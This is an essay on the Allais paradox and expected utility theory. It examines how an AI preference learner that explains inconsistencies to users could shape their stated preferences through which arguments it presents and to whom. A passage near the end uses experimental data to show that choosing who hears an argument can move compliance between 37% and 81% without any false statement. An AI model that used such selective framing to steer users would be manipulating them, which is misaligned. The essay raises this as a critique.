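# How manipulable reflection is when AI systems guide users toward consistent choices

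## The Allais paradox and the idea of correcting a choice

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under risk, and economists and statisticians have used it both to describe decisions and to advise people on them. But many people make risky choices that do not fit the theory whatever their tastes, and some change those choices once somebody explains the conflict. Decision theorists have often treated the revised choice as the better guide to what the person wants. This assumes that the explanation helped the person see something and did not simply push them toward an answer. The assumption matters more when the explanation comes from an AI system that also learns the person's preferences from the revised answer.

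### Expected utility and its axioms

A gamble, in this theory, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A person's utility function *u* gives every outcome a number, and the expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Under expected utility theory, a rational person picks the gamble with the highest expected utility, but the utilities are a matter of taste. Someone who values a second million far less than the first will turn down gambles that a bolder person accepts, and both can satisfy the theory.

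The case for the formula rests on axioms, which are rules of consistency between choices. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a set of axioms in 1947 for gambles with known probabilities. The statistician Leonard Savage published another in 1954 for situations where the probabilities are not given. Anyone whose preferences obey either set chooses as if maximising expected utility.

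One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires that a person who finds *f* at least as good as *g*, and *g* at least as good as *h*, also finds *f* at least as good as *h*. Another is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduced it with the example of a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win. By the principle, he should therefore buy even though he doesn't know who will win.

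In *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) set out the formal axiom that Savage built on this idea. It concerns two pairs of options, *f* and *g*, and *f′* and *g′*. Outside some event *E*, *f* gives the same outcomes as *g*, and *f′* gives the same outcomes as *g′*. Inside *E*, *f* matches *f′* and *g* matches *g′*. A person who finds *f* at least as good as *g* must then also find *f′* at least as good as *g′*. In plain words, replacing an outcome that two options share with another shared outcome should not change the choice between them.

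Von Neumann and Morgenstern's successors used a version in terms of probabilities, called independence. Independence holds when, for any gambles *p*, *q* and *r* and any probability α strictly between 0 and 1, a person finds *p* at least as good as *q* exactly when they find "*p* with probability α, otherwise *r*" at least as good as "*q* with probability α, otherwise *r*". The two versions are not mathematically equivalent, as Mongin stresses in *The Allais paradox*, although the early writers on both sides of the debate conflated them.

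### Two problems and four answer patterns

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that leads many people to break this axiom. His prizes were 100 million and 500 million francs. Savage restated the problems in dollars, with somewhat larger sums:

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First problem | **S**: $500,000 for certain | **R**: 10% chance of $2.5 million, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
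| Second problem | **S′**: 11% chance of $500,000, 89% chance of nothing | **R′**: 10% chance of $2.5 million, 90% chance of nothing |

A person can answer in four ways. Choosing the safer option both times (SS′) or the riskier option both times (RR′) obeys the sure-thing principle. Choosing the safer option first and the riskier one second (SR′) is the Allais pattern, which violates the principle. The reverse (RS′) violates it in the opposite direction.

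A little algebra shows what is wrong with SR′ from the standpoint of the theory. Preferring S to R means that

u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2.5m) + 0.89 u($500,000) + 0.01 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($500,000) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($500,000) > 0.10 u($2.5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Preferring R′ to S′ means that

0.10 u($2.5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000) + 0.89 u($0),

and subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides gives

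0.10 u($2.5m) + 0.01 u($0) > 0.11 u($500,000).

The second and fourth lines contradict each other, so no utility function can produce SR′, however cautious the person. The subtractions remove the part that both options share, which is an 89% chance of $500,000 in the first problem and an 89% chance of nothing in the second. Each problem is then a choice between $500,000 for certain and ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. A person may choose either, but the sure-thing principle requires the same choice in both problems.

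Violations are common. Mongin reports rates from 27% to 61% in the five studies that first tested the paradox experimentally, between 1968 and 1979. The highest rate came from a version whose numbers the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had carefully adjusted. People who break the rule on Allais's own problems mostly do so in the SR′ direction.

### Savage changes his second choice

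In May 1952 Savage presented his axioms at a conference on risk in Paris. Over lunch Allais put the two problems to him, and Savage answered SR′, against his own theory. He took the conflict seriously. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he wrote that someone who has tentatively accepted a theory of rational choice must study the cases in which it seems to lead them astray, and decide each one by reflection. His own reflection began with a redrawing of the problems as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets:

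| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| R | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| S′ | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| R′ | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Savage reasoned that if one of the tickets from 12 to 100 comes up, his choice makes no difference in either problem. He could concentrate on tickets 1 to 11, where the two problems are identical. He found that he would not give up a gift of $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million, so he kept S in the first problem and moved from R′ to S′ in the second. He would also have been consistent if he had kept R′ and moved from S to R.

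Savage wrote that in reversing his preference he had "corrected an error", though he admitted that his first answers still attracted him. To explain how a matter of taste could be an error, he described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. A radio would bring the total to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling to the man next to the price of the car. The man then reflects that if he already owned the car, he would certainly not pay $93.85 for a radio.

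In both stories the change of mind follows a change in how the options look. Dietrich and colleagues searched Savage's account for an ordinary mistake in his first answers and found none. Allais's wording had given him every prize and probability, and nothing suggests that he misread them or acted against his better judgement. But the two presentations emphasized different comparisons. The original wording of the second problem draws attention to the difference between a 90% and an 89% chance of nothing, which seems negligible. In the ticket table, the same one-point difference appears as the difference between some risk of getting nothing and no risk. Both descriptions are accurate. On their reading, Savage sided with the preference he formed in front of the table because he approved of the table as a way of looking at risk. That was natural for him, since his theory defines options in that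 form, but someone with no training in decision theory might not approve of it.

Savage also chose the layout of the tickets. Mongin repeats the economist Ole Hagen's 1972 objection that other layouts fit Allais's probabilities equally well but do not make the two problems match. If R′ pays its $2.5 million on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11, the chance of winning is still 10%, but deleting the tickets on which the options agree no longer leaves the same choice in both problems. Mongin calls Savage's argument specious for this reason, which seems too strong. Anyone who already accepts that only prizes and probabilities matter must rank S′ and R′ the same way under every layout, and may then reason with whichever is most convenient. Hagen's point does show that the table is persuasive only to people who grant that it doesn't matter which tickets carry which prizes. This does not hold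 in some theories of choice, such as those that give a role to regret.

### Allais's defence of the original choices

Allais did not think that Savage had an error to correct. Mongin shows from the proceedings of the Paris conference that the two sides disagreed about how a rational person should choose. They already largely agreed that real people fail to maximise expected utility, which is what later textbooks often present the paradox as showing. Allais required only that a rational person rank options in an orderly way, use objective probabilities where they exist, and refuse a gamble when another gives at least as good a chance of doing well at every level of prize. These requirements do not entail the sure-thing principle.

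He then gave reasons for choosing SR′. A very prudent person may take S because it guarantees a large sum, but see no reason for the same caution in the second problem, where both options will probably pay nothing. Allais also held that the parts of a gamble can complement one another, so the worth of each depends on the others. An 11% chance of $500,000 can be worth more when the other 89% also pays $500,000, because together they make a certainty, than when the other 89% pays nothing. Striking out the shared part, as Savage did, removes the certainty that a prudent person cares about. Mongin judges that these reasons are enough to rebut the charge of irrationality, but that they do not by themselves show that a rational person has to choose SR′.

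Allais also believed that reflection could count against the axiom. In a passage quoted in English in *A Million for Sure*, he wrote that people accept it without much thought because they do not realise all its implications. He and Savage kept arguing by letter until March 1953. According to Heukelom's *A history of the Allais paradox* (2014), the two sides never found common ground.

### Gilboa's test

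If careful people can end up on either side, one option is to let each person judge for themselves. In *Questions in Decision Theory*, Gilboa (2010) proposes a definition from his earlier work with David Schmeidler, under which behaviour is rational for a person if they do not wish to change it after being confronted with an analysis of it. The analysis must contain no new facts about the world, so regret at seeing that one's choices form a cycle counts, but regret at having lost a bet does not. By this test SR′ was irrational for Savage, who gave it up, and rational for Allais, who knew the arguments and kept to it.

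The test distinguishes mistakes, which are violations that people correct on reflection, from intentional violations, which they knowingly keep. It also makes an axiom's standing an empirical matter that may vary with education, profession or culture. Gilboa argues that if people want to change their choices once they understand the theory, teaching it will help them by their own standards. If they don't, he argues, the theory has failed as advice and theorists should change it.

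Gilboa concedes that someone who understands the theory can count as irrational while someone who doesn't counts as rational. Suppose A and B both answer in the Allais pattern, and a theorist explains independence to them. A understands and wants to switch, so A's behaviour counts as irrational. B understands nothing and keeps the same answer, so B's behaviour counts as rational. Gilboa notes that a theorist can sometimes measure regret by giving the same problem again after the explanation. That measure can't distinguish A from a person who switches out of deference to an expert. Decision makers judge their own choices, but someone else decides what they hear before they do so.

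### Preferences that people form while answering

A large body of psychological research suggests that people often have no settled preference before they are asked and construct one while answering. This makes it harder to call a changed answer a correction, a description that fits best when the first answer misreported a preference the person already had. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino in which players chose between pairs of bets using chips worth 25 cents. In one such pair, the first bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, while the second offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Players chose the two bets about equally often. Yet when the researchers asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet,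 87% of those who had chosen the first put a higher price on the second. Such reversals violate procedure invariance, the assumption that a preference does not depend on the method of asking for it. Economists who tried to eliminate the effect mostly failed. Those who succeeded used markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, so it is unclear whether the players had discovered their preferences or had learned to avoid the penalties.

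### The process in four steps

An AI system can now take the part that Savage played for himself, and that Gilboa gave to the visiting theorist. The process has four steps:

1. A person makes choices that conflict with an axiom, for instance by answering SR′.
2. An AI system explains the conflict. It might display Savage's ticket table, put Allais's case for prudence, or do both in either order.
3. The person revises one of the choices, gives up the axiom, or leaves everything as it was.
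4. The system takes the final answer as evidence of what the person wants, and relies on it when it next advises the person or acts for them.

A system that carries out the fourth step is a preference learner, meaning that it infers what a person wants from choices, statements or feedback and acts on the inference. Developers already train language models in a broadly similar way through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare or rate a model's outputs and training steers the model toward what they favoured. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many of these judgements are not stable preferences. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. These raters were not revising gambles and nobody had argued with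 them, so the result bears only on the fourth step. It indicates that what a system learns can depend heavily on which answers its designers accept as preferences.

The second and third steps raise the issue of procedure-dependence, which is how much the outcome of reflection varies with how it is conducted, including the order, wording, selection and source of the arguments. If procedure-dependence is low, a person reaches much the same conclusion whoever explains the conflict and however they explain it. If it is high, whoever runs the procedure has some power over the result and can use it for preference shaping, which means changing what a person wants rather than finding out what they want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further and argues that asking about preferences itself helps form them, so AI systems cannot avoid some influence of this kind. The argument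 is theoretical and does not establish how large the influence is in any given case.

Suppose a person answers SR′ and switches to SS′ after seeing the ticket table, but would have kept SR′ after hearing Allais's case for prudence instead. The system records a consistent preference for the safer options, just as it would if the person had always held that preference and had made a mistake on the second problem.

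## Why consistency does not say which choice to change

A person who answers SR′ can satisfy the sure-thing principle by changing to either SS′ or RR′. The principle rules out choosing S and R′ together, but it allows either choice on its own. Explaining the conflict therefore does not establish what the person prefers, and a preference learner given only the final answers will infer opposite preferences from the two revisions.

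### What a learner infers from the final answers

Utility has no natural zero or unit, so we can set u($0) = 0 and u($2.5m) = 1. The only unknown is then x = u($500,000), which lies between 0 and 1. Once the shared part of each problem cancels, a person who maximises expected utility prefers the safer option in both problems when 0.11x > 0.10, or x > 10/11 (about 0.91). So SS′ implies that x is above 10/11, and RR′ implies that it is below.

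Suppose the learner starts out treating every value of x between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its mean estimate after the answers is then the midpoint of the range that remains. Now let it choose for the person between $500,000 for certain, worth x, and an 80% chance of $2.5 million, worth 0.80:

| Final answers | Remaining range of x | Mean estimate | What the system chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS′ | 10/11 to 1 | 0.95 | $500,000 for certain |
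| RR′ | 0 to 10/11 | 0.45 | The gamble |

Both people began with the same two answers and each changed one. The exact estimates depend on the uniform starting assumption, but any learner that begins with some uncertainty on both sides of 10/11 ends up with a mean above it after SS′ and below it after RR′. There are therefore always gambles that the learner would refuse for one person and accept for the other.

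No value of x fits SR′, so a learner committed to expected utility has to assume that one of the unrevised answers was a slip. If slips are equally likely in both problems, SR′ is as probable when x is high as when it is low, because either way the person got one answer right and one wrong. The mean estimate of x therefore stays at its starting value of 0.5. The learner gets information about x only from the revision, and a system that also supplies the arguments could exploit this.

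### Cycles and the nearest consistent ranking

Longer conflicts have more ways out. Suppose someone prefers a job in Lisbon to one in Oslo, the job in Oslo to one in Turin, and the job in Turin to the one in Lisbon. This cycle violates transitivity, and reversing any one of the three comparisons repairs it:

| Comparison reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| Lisbon over Oslo | Oslo, Turin, Lisbon |
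| Oslo over Turin | Turin, Lisbon, Oslo |
| Turin over Lisbon | Lisbon, Oslo, Turin |

Each job comes first in one of the rankings, so an adviser who chooses which comparison to question can put any job first. Dietrich and colleagues make the same point against economists who want to correct people's errors on their behalf. To repair a cycle, the economist has to find a fault in how the person formed one particular preference, and cannot tell from the cycle alone where that fault is.

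One response is to ask for more information about the preferences. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) describes a formal procedure for fitting a new preference into an existing ranking that conflicts with it. To determine which old preferences to give up, the procedure needs a second ranking, of the person's preferences rather than of the options, which people may not have. The procedure also accepts the new preference without question, so whoever prompted that preference has already determined part of the result.

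Another response is to change as little as possible. *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, a post by the pseudonymous niplav on the forum LessWrong, represents preferences as arrows between options and searches for the complete ranking that requires adding or deleting the fewest arrows. Often several rankings tie. For the three jobs, all three rankings in the table are equally close. Across all possible patterns of arrows among four options, niplav counted an average of about 3.4 equally close rankings, and the average rose in samples of larger patterns, contrary to niplav's expectation. Many of these patterns are far messier than a real person's preferences, so the averages are weak evidence of how often people face such ties. One reader commented that resolving human conflicts should draw on what people want their preferences to be, not only on which repair is simplest.

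Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, reach a more encouraging result by counting how often a person makes each choice. They score each possible ranking of the options by counting, for each choice, the available options ranked above the chosen one, multiplying that number by the choice's frequency in the data, and adding up the results. The ranking with the lowest total is closest to the person's behaviour, and they prove that it is unique for almost all possible data. Ties require frequencies that balance exactly, which is rare in a long record of purchases.

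But two Allais problems, each answered once, produce a tie, because moving to either SS′ or RR′ overrides one answer. Repeating questions would break the tie, though not always for a good reason. If a questioner asks about Lisbon and Oslo three times, Oslo and Turin three times, and Turin and Lisbon twice, and the person answers the same way every time, the preference for Turin over Lisbon is dropped because the questioner asked about that pair least often.

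### Giving up the axiom

The person may also keep both answers and reject the sure-thing principle. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, defend this by arguing that the value of what happens depends partly on what could have happened. They describe a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal claims to it. Many people would prefer a fair lottery to simply giving either patient the kidney. Expected utility theory cannot represent that preference, because the lottery's utility is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which cannot exceed both. Yet the preference seems reasonable, since the patient who dies at least had a chance. Similarly, in the Allais problems, winning nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a certain $500,000 than for someone who would probably have won nothing anyway.

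The economist Paul Samuelson defended the axiom in 1952 by observing that a coin lands either heads or tails. If it lands heads, the prize for tails never materialises, so that prize should not affect a choice about the prize for heads. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this conflates the claim that only what actually happens matters with the claim that the value of what would happen under one condition does not depend on what would happen under another. The axiom expresses the second claim. Neither claim implies the other, so the intuitive appeal of the first does not establish the second. The reply is logically sound, but only people who care about what might have been can use it to defend their choices. Someone who chose R′ because 89% and 90% looked alike can't.

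Bradley and Stefánsson also discuss a rival theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, which attributes SR′ to caution about risk. In this theory, a person's attitudes include utilities, probabilities and a risk function r, which determines how much weight a given chance of doing better receives. With r(p) = p², for example, R is worth 0.99²x + 0.10²(1 − x), while S′ is worth 0.11²x and R′ is worth 0.10². The person then prefers S to R if x is above 0.33 and R′ to S′ if x is below 0.83, so SR′ is consistent for any x in between. A learner built on this theory would find no conflict and would treat both original answers as informative. Whether the person has anything to revise thus depends on which theory the designers build into the system.

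### Redescribing the outcomes

Some philosophers keep both the axiom and the SR′ answers by describing the outcomes in more detail. Ticket 1 in Savage's table pays nothing under both R and R′. If the outcome under R is "nothing, with regret" and the outcome under R′ is "nothing, without regret", then R and R′ no longer match on that ticket. The sure-thing principle then does not apply, so SR′ does not violate it.

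The amount of regret this takes depends on x. Let "nothing, with regret" have utility −k. Preferring S to R now requires 0.11x + 0.01k > 0.10, and preferring R′ to S′ still requires x < 10/11. When x is below 10/11, both preferences hold if k is greater than 10 − 11x. At x = 0.9, a k of just over 0.1 is enough. At x = 0.8, k must exceed 1.2, which makes the regret worse than losing the whole difference in utility between $2.5 million and nothing. Ordinary regret could therefore explain SR′ in people whose x is just below 10/11, but it is unlikely to explain it in everyone.

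Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, raise several objections to redescribing outcomes. It preserves the axiom only in a logically trivial way, because the axiom no longer applies to the choices. The redescription is incomplete, because a person who takes S may also regret missing $2.5 million if one of tickets 2 to 11 comes up. The strategy also ignores the existing theories of regret and disappointment, which Baccelli and Mongin use to test it.

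Baccelli and Mongin first consider someone who picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. For the safer option, that maximum is 1 − x, from missing the large prize on tickets 2 to 11. For the riskier option it is x, from missing $500,000 on ticket 1. These numbers are the same in both problems, so the person makes the same choice in both. This theory satisfies the axiom but does not produce SR′. Disappointment depends instead on how a prize compares with what the same gamble would have paid on other tickets. In Allais's original francs, the average payoff is 139 million for R and 50 million for R′, so winning nothing is more disappointing after R. A theory based on disappointment can produce SR′, but it violates the axiom. They conclude that neither theory can both explain the choices and preserve the principle.

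Without some limit, redescription would also remove the cycle of jobs, because "Lisbon when the alternative was Oslo" and "Lisbon when the alternative was Turin" could count as different outcomes. Mamou discusses an argument of this kind by the philosopher John Broome, who concluded that transitivity constrains no one unless rationality also limits which outcomes a person may treat as different. A rival proposal is to ask the person which distinctions they really make and use those. Baccelli and Mongin doubt that this would work for the Allais problems. People may well say that they would have regretted choosing R, but this does not show that they distinguish outcomes the way the theorist needs.

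The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz is more sympathetic to redescription. He would keep the simple expected utility rule and put the constraints on the utility function instead, though he grants that defining utility over material goods alone and changing the rule may be more convenient for some applications. If the designers of a preference learner define outcomes as sums of money, the system will treat a person's aversion to regret as an inconsistency and may try to talk them out of it.

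### What Savage's reasoning establishes

Savage nevertheless ended up with a definite answer, and Dietrich and colleagues reconstruct how he got there. They rely on Broome's account of reasoning as a conscious process that forms new attitudes from existing ones by rules that seem right to the person. Their reconstruction has four stages:

1. Savage brings his first reactions with him, including the preference for R′ over S′.
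2. Looking at the ticket table, he finds that he prefers S′ if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, and that he is indifferent if any other ticket does. These are spontaneous reactions, as his first ones were.
3. He combines them by a rule that seems right to him and concludes that he prefers S′ to R′ overall.
4. He now has two contradictory preferences, and the older one disappears.

Only the third stage is reasoning. Broome holds that reasoning can create an attitude but cannot remove one, so the last stage has to happen by itself. Savage described something similar. When he found a cycle among three of his own preferences and considered them side by side, he found that at least one was no longer a preference.

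Dietrich and colleagues think this shows that a person can reason their way to satisfying the axiom without first believing that rationality requires it. But it does not show that Savage had more reason to keep the new preference than the old one. He reasoned his way to S′ and merely felt drawn to R′, but they argue that a conclusion is no more secure than its premises, and one of his premises was his gut reaction to the table. Somebody else could follow the same steps, reach the same contradiction and lose the preference for S′ instead. Even if the preference for R′ does fade, it might return when the person next sees the problem in its original wording.

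"Error" has two meanings here. Economists who design policies to help people avoid mistakes mean inattention, missing information or weak self-control, which almost anyone would recognise as faults. Savage meant a preference that he disowned on reflection. Such an error is real for the person who makes it, but an outsider cannot infer it from the inconsistency.

The reconstruction rests on a short passage of introspection, and the authors concede that the old preference may have vanished before the new one formed, though their main conclusion doesn't depend on this. They also grant that Savage had at first overlooked how his choice between S′ and R′ relates to the same choice limited to tickets 1 to 11. Noticing this relation reveals the conflict but doesn't show which choice to change.

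### When the person has no settled ranking

The argument so far has assumed that x has some exact value, even if nobody knows it. Expected utility theory guarantees this through the axiom of completeness, which requires that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. A person with incomplete preferences has no ranking for some pairs of options. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes a model by the mathematician Robert Aumann in which such a person has a set of utility functions and prefers one option to another only when all of them agree.

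Suppose a person's x is a range from 0.85 to 0.95 instead of a single number. The range includes 10/11, so some of the person's utility functions rank S above R and others rank R above S, and the same is true of S′ and R′. The person therefore has no preference within either pair. This differs from indifference, which a small improvement would break. If S paid slightly more, so that x rose by 0.001, an indifferent person would prefer S. The person with the range would still have no preference, because 0.851 to 0.951 also includes 10/11.

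If this person picks S and then R′, neither choice goes against a preference, but there is still a modest reason to coordinate them. Suppose the person will play one of the two problems for real, selected at random. For every exact value of x other than 10/11, either SS′ or RR′ has a higher expected utility than SR′. But SS′ is better at the top of the range and RR′ at the bottom, so the person has no reason to change one choice rather than the other, and either revision is permissible.

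McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, argue that incomplete preferences are common and reasonable. Preferences can be incomplete because values are imprecise, as when a hat is worth somewhere between $10 and $20 to a buyer, or because values conflict, as for Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who is torn between joining the fight against the Nazis and staying with his mother. In such cases, different descriptions of the same options can lead to different choices, none of them wrong. They do not extend this argument to the sure-thing principle, because they find independence far more compelling than completeness. *Choices without preferences*, a related analysis, holds that people who lack a ranking can still choose sensibly by following arbitrary but coherent policies. If that is right, someone who settles on SS′ may only be adopting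 a policy, and a learner that infers x > 10/11 from that choice would then attribute to them a preference they do not have.

Nielsen and Rigotti measured how often people lack a ranking. They had over 1,300 people compare small gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. Participants could say they did not know which gamble they preferred, and the researchers left those comparisons out when estimating the preferences that determined payment. About 39% of the main sample used this option at least once, but participants chose it in only about 3% of all comparisons. The share of people who used it was the same when the probabilities were known, which suggests that their tastes were unsettled rather than their beliefs. When the researchers removed the option and forced a choice, violations of transitivity became far more common, and incompleteness and indifference together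 could explain about a third of them.

The 3% figure suggests that most simple choices express a preference. But it may be too low for the cases that matter here, because 95% of participants also reversed at least one preference they had stated as strict. Nielsen and Rigotti interpret these reversals as incompleteness that people did not report, though they acknowledge that error could explain some of them. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that the payment scheme did not strictly reward truthful answers. In their own experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger. Choices that departed from expected utility often did not fit even very general models of complete preferences, so the likelier explanation was that people could not rank the options. Participants were uncertain about the shapes rather than their own tastes, so the result is only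 indirect evidence about Allais's problems.

### Revisions with better support

Some revisions are not arbitrary, because they correct a mistake. If a person chose R′ because they misread the 11% chance in S′ as 1%, that choice rested on a false belief, while their choice of S did not. Moving to SS′ corrects the mistake, and the person would agree that it does, whatever they thought of the axiom.

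Weaker evidence about where a slip occurred also helps. Suppose people slip 5% of the time in the first problem and 20% of the time in the second, perhaps because its probabilities are harder to compare. SR′ is then 4.75 times as likely from someone with x above 10/11 as from someone with x below it. The learner with the uniform starting point would raise the probability of a high x from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 3. The low range is still more likely, but the original answers now help distinguish the two ranges, which they did not do when slips were equally common in both problems.

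With enough data, a researcher can sometimes identify which choices were errors. The economist Dembo has developed a method that does this using one person's choices from many overlapping menus. Applied to an existing laboratory dataset, it put most people's error rates between 5% and 14.5%. The method assumes that each person has a consistent underlying preference and makes errors at random. Both assumptions may fail for the Allais pattern, because people deviate mostly in one direction and some defend their answers.

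An adviser could also break the tie by asking a further question, such as whether the person would take $500,000 for certain or a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. The answer again depends on whether x is above 10/11, as does the choice between a 5.5% chance of $500,000 and a 5% chance of $2.5 million. But the question with the certain payout resembles the comparison in Savage's table, and the question with two small chances resembles Allais's wording of the second problem. A person who answered SR′ may well take the safer option in the former and the riskier option in the latter, so the adviser's choice of question may determine the answer.

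## What people do when they hear arguments about an axiom

Savage had a stake in the axiom he defended, so his change of mind is weak evidence of what other people would do. In 1952, he and the economist Milton Friedman argued that the axioms' intuitive appeal was indirect evidence for expected utility theory, because people would not deliberately break a rule that appealed to them. The economist Chris Starmer objected in 2005 that this argument assumes a link between how people judge a principle and what they choose, which only evidence can establish. One way to get such evidence is to let people choose, give them an argument against their choice, and let them choose again.

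### The early experiments

Many decision theorists expected people to accept the axioms after hearing the arguments for them. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) trace this expectation to writers of the 1960s such as Howard Raiffa, who thought that violations came from misunderstanding and that reasonable people would comply after a proper explanation.

In a pioneering experiment published in 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon gave business executives problems that tested several axioms, then talked through their answers with them. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) describes these conversations as free-form discussions. The executives tended to find transitivity compelling and to want to correct their violations of it. But MacCrimmon led the discussions himself, and the executives could have worked out from his questions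 which answers he thought were right. Some may have changed their answers to match, which psychologists call a demand effect.

In 1974, Moskowitz studied the effects of feedback and of how the problems were represented. He used Allais's problems and related ones named after the French economist Morlat, who, according to Mongin, had partly anticipated the paradox. Both factors matter for interpreting Savage's story, because someone who sees a new layout and hears an argument at the same time may be responding to either.

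In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky published *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*. They gave 29 people a version of the Allais problems with hypothetical prizes. People who had violated the sure-thing principle then received an argument for it, and those who had obeyed it received an argument for Allais's answers. When they chose again, the most common pattern was still to violate the principle.

Slovic and Tversky's experiment improved on one-sided designs by arguing in both directions. If an experimenter argues only for the axiom, a wish to please and a genuine insight both increase compliance, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed. In this experiment, a wish to please would have pushed some people toward the axiom and others away from it. But the sample was very small. If half of 29 people violate a principle, the 95% margin of error is about ±18 percentage points. The prizes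 were also imaginary, so people lost nothing by answering carelessly.

### A larger experiment with real money

Humphrey and Kruse (2024) repeated the design online with 147 paid volunteers at the University of Osnabrück. Each person made 30 choices between lotteries, in random order, and two of these choices formed a pair of Allais-type problems. The screen showed every option as a strip of 100 numbered tickets. Tickets 26 to 100 paid the same amount whichever option the person took, so the display resembled Savage's ticket table from the start. Humphrey and Kruse used the other 28 choices to check that people behaved online as they do in a laboratory. These choices allowed 12 tests of expected utility theory, nine of which reproduced violations known from earlier research.

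Participants then saw the two Allais-type problems together, along with their own answers and an argument. Those who had violated the principle read an argument for obeying it, while those who had obeyed it read Allais's argument for SR′. The instructions attributed the argument to "some economists" and said that nobody had to follow it and that there were no right or wrong answers. Everyone then made the two choices again. Each person was paid the result of one of their 32 choices, selected at random by a computer. The average payment was €13.05, including €5 for taking part.

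The published figures for individual changes imply the following totals:

| First answers | Argument shown | People | Then complied | Then SR′ | Then RS′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied (SS′ or RR′) | Allais's | 87 | 54 | 31 | 2 |
| Violated (SR′ or RS′) | Savage's | 60 | 32 | 19 | 9 |
| Everyone | | 147 | 86 | 50 | 11 |

The number of violations barely changed, from 60 to 61 (about 41% both times), because similar numbers of people switched in each direction. Over half of the violators came to obey the principle, and 33 of the people who had obeyed it began to violate it.

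The kind of violation changed too. Before the arguments, there was no clear Allais paradox: violations were split fairly evenly, with at least 33 people answering SR′ and at most 27 answering RS′. Humphrey and Kruse attribute this to the paradox's known sensitivity to the prizes and probabilities used, though the ticket display may have contributed. After the arguments, 50 people answered SR′ and 11 answered RS′. If the two patterns were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

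Savage's argument helped produce this imbalance by reducing the number of RS′ answers. Sixteen people who had started with RS′ switched to compliance. Humphrey and Kruse suggest that people treat RS′ as a mistake because no argument supports it, and they know of none themselves. They acknowledge that giving people arguments for compliance and for SR′, but none for RS′, can itself favour a systematic Allais paradox.

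They also conclude that Allais's argument was more persuasive than Savage's, because 31 people moved from compliance to SR′ and only 16 moved the other way. But Savage's argument converted at least as large a share of the people who initially disagreed with it. Allais's argument converted 31 of the 87 people who began by complying, or 36%. Savage's converted 16 of the people who began with SR′, of whom there were between 33 and 42, or 38% to 48%. More people moved toward SR′ because most people began by complying.

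### Choosing who hears an argument

Humphrey and Kruse gave everyone an opposing argument. An adviser doesn't have to do that. Their data allow a rough calculation of how the group would have answered if only some people had received an argument, on the assumption that the others would have repeated their first answers:

| Who hears an opposing argument | Final compliance | Final SR′ |
|---|---|---|
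| Nobody | 87 of 147 (59%) | at least 33 (22%) |
| Everyone, as in the experiment | 86 of 147 (59%) | 50 (34%) |
| Only violators | 87 + 32 = 119 of 147 (81%) | 19 (13%) |
| Only compliers | 54 of 147 (37%) | at least 64 (44%) |

So the same people, with the same two arguments available, would have complied at a rate of either 81% or 37%, depending on which of them heard an argument. The adviser could produce either rate without saying anything false.

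The policy that leads to 81% compliance also looks like ordinary helpfulness. An adviser who explains inconsistencies will speak only to people who have them, and will have no reason to mention Allais's arguments for violating the axiom to someone who already satisfies it. An observer who saw only the final answers might conclude that four in five people accept the sure-thing principle once they understand it, although 33 of the 87 people who originally complied abandoned it when they heard the case against it.

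The result also bears on the ethics of nudges, interventions that steer people's choices without removing any options. The economist Robert Sugden has called the arguments in Slovic and Tversky's experiment a classic example of a nudge. Defenders often say that nudges help people avoid choices they would themselves regard as mistakes. Humphrey and Kruse think results like theirs rule out this defence for nudges toward the sure-thing principle. That conclusion is a little too strong, since 32 of the 60 violators did change their answers after a single argument. But one could cite the 31 compliers who moved to SR′ as similar support for a nudge in that direction.

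### What people would have done without an argument

The range from 37% to 81% assumes that people who heard no argument would not have changed their answers. The experiment cannot test this assumption because it had no control group of people who simply answered again. The assumption is unlikely to be exactly true, since people often answer the same question differently on two occasions. The argument screen also showed the two problems side by side, whereas most people had first seen them far apart among 30 choices. Seeing them together may have been enough to reveal the conflict to some people.

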